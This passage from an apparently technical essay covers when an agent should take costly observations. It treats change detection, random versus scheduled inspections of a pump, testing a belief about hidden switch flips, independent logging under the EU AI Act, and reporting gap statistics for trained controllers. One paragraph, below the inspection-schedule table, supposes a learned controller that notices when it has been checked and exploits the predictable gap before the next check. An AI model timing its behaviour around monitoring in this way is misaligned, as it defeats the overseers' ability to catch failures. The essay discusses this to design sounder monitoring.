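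In this kind of detector every gap ends eventually, because the probability that a change has happened rises between readings. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a change is 5 per cent per step and the detector takes a reading once the probability reaches 0.306, so it never skips more than eight readings in a row. With the same threshold and an assumed chance of 0.05 per cent per step, it could skip about 730. This limit, too, is reliable only if the assumed rate is accurate.

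The detector also needs a description of what readings look like after a change. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024) relax this requirement in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*. The designer specifies a family of possible changes and builds the detector for the one that is hardest to detect, if the family has such a member. They tested the method on simulated data and on real public health data.

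### Random observation times

Inspections at regular intervals can miss a recurring fault every time. Suppose a tank attached to the pump fills every 32 minutes, and a valve sticks for five minutes at the same point in each cycle. An engineer who inspects every 32 minutes has an 84 per cent chance of never seeing the fault, and otherwise sees it at every inspection.

If inspections come at completely random times, 32 minutes apart on average, the chance of catching any one of these faults is

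$$1 - e^{-5/32} \approx 0.14.$$

This is slightly below the 16 per cent for regular inspections of faults at random times, because two inspections sometimes fall within the same fault. But no fault can now stay hidden by matching the schedule. After 20 cycles, or less than 11 hours, the chance that the engineer has missed the valve every time is about 4 per cent.

The larger drawback of completely random inspections is that lasting failures take longer to detect. The average wait after a failure is 32 minutes instead of 16, and there is no upper limit. A compromise is to divide the day into 32-minute blocks and inspect at one random moment in each. The table compares the three schedules for faults and failures that occur at random times.

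| Timing of inspections | Five-minute faults caught | Average delay for a lasting failure | Longest delay | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 32 minutes | 16% | 16 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.063 |
| At a random moment in each 32-minute block | 16% | 19 minutes | 64 minutes | 0.069 |
| Completely random | 14% | 32 minutes | No limit | 0.095 |

Checking at a random moment in each block is enough to catch the valve, because the valve's timing doesn't depend on the checks. It may not be enough for overseeing a learned controller that can tell when it has been checked. The controller could learn that after each check, nobody will look again until the next block begins. If the checks are completely random, the controller can't use the time since the last one to predict the next.

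Observing at random times helps little when nothing in the environment responds to the observation schedule. The detector in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection* detected changes sooner when it timed its readings by the current probability of a change than when it took the same number at random. The difference was large when changes were rare and nearly vanished when they were frequent. A designer can combine the two methods by letting the agent choose most of its observations and adding a few at random.

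### Observations that test the model

Some observations are worth making even when the agent's model predicts otherwise, because the model may be wrong. The measurement leniency of Krale and colleagues adds observations only where they would be worthwhile under a milder model. It therefore cannot correct a mistake that both models share, whereas an observation made regardless of either model can.

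The agent's observations must test the belief in question. The agent that believes the hidden switch flips with probability 0.2 per step, when the true figure is 0.01, would learn nothing about the flip rate from single looks 1,000 steps apart, because after that long the switch is equally likely to be on or off at either rate. It should instead look on two consecutive steps. The probability of seeing no flips in twenty such pairs would be about 1 per cent if its belief were right and 82 per cent at the true rate.

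Each look reduces the reward by 1.5, so one pair every 1,000 steps reduces it by 0.003 per step. Without looking, the agent earns 0.5 per step by guessing. Once it knows the true rate, it can look about every 20 steps and earn about 0.84 per step after subtracting the 1.5 for each look. The tests take 20,000 steps to reach this point, but the improvement would make up for the reward lost to testing within about 200 more steps. If the original belief was right, the agent loses at most 0.003 per step while it keeps testing.

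The agent should keep testing its model, even after the model has passed every earlier test, because the world may change. Many exploration methods spend a shrinking share of time exploring, which is sensible if the world is fixed. But if the rate of tests falls in proportion to $1/t$, an agent that has run for a million steps will wait on the order of a million more for its next test. With a constant rate, the wait stays the same however long the agent has run. The best evidence for regular testing comes from the bandit method DAL, but its learner sees its results without a penalty for observing them.

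### A record that does not depend on looking

A separate recorder can show afterwards what happened in a gap. If a gauge stores the pump's pressure and flow every second, whether or not the agent inspects, an investigator can later find slow drift and the five-minute faults that the agent's inspections missed. The recorder can help shorten a failure only if someone reads the data before the failure ends.

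The agent itself should use such a record when it can, which is often. But in some systems, sending or analysing an observation takes more resources than making it. The drone with little bandwidth, for example, can store data that it cannot transmit. Where the measurement itself is costly or harmful, as with a blood test, a complete record is impossible, but the log can still mark each skipped test as missing so that a later reader at least knows where the gaps are.

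*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help monitor the system's operation and its performance after release. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification systems. It sets no sampling rate, so a log of everything the pump agent observed and did might well comply even if it contained nothing about the time between inspections.

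Article 19, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws may set different periods. Six months of logs is enough to investigate most sudden failures, but investigating drift over several years would require a longer record.

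None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards appear. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

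Whether the Act would cover the pump agent depends on the agent's purpose. Annex III includes critical infrastructure, so a controller that prevents dangerous failures at a waterworks might count as high-risk. Under the new regulation, a system does not have a safety function if its only purpose is, for example, automation or better performance. The regulation also moved machinery to the part of Annex I for products governed mainly by their own sector's legislation, so a controller sold as part of a machine may fall mainly under machinery law.

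A full record of the machine's activity can still leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or failed oversight. For the pump, this would mean recording when the manager opened the agent's log and what she did in response, in addition to keeping the log itself.

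### What to report about a trained controller

Researchers often report how many observations an agent makes per episode, which gives only the average gap. Suppose one agent inspects the pump every 32 minutes, while another repeats nine 10-minute gaps followed by one of 230 minutes. Both have an average gap of 32 minutes, and the second has a median gap of 10. But the second agent spends 72 per cent of its time in the long gaps, so a lasting failure goes unseen for 84 minutes on average, compared with 16 for the first. Reports should therefore give the whole distribution of gaps and the share of time spent in long ones.

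It should also give the longest gap, how long the agent ran, and whether anything enforced a limit on gaps. An agent whose longest gap in 100 hours was 40 minutes may still wait four hours between inspections in a situation it did not meet in those 100 hours. A timer that forces an inspection after 40 minutes prevents this, as long as the timer works.

Neither figure measures how well the agent copes with an event in a gap. Testers can measure this by injecting rare events into a simulation at times that do not depend on when the agent looks. For the pump, these could include faults of two, five and twenty minutes, lasting failures, slow drift, and failures to which the agent's model gives zero probability. Testers should then report, for each kind of event and length of gap, the share of events the agent detected, how long detection took and how much reward the agent lost. If the agent detects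 all of 300 injected faults of one kind, it probably misses fewer than 1 per cent of such faults. The wheat-growing agent would need a similar test before anyone relied on it in a field, because its simulation contained no pests or disease.
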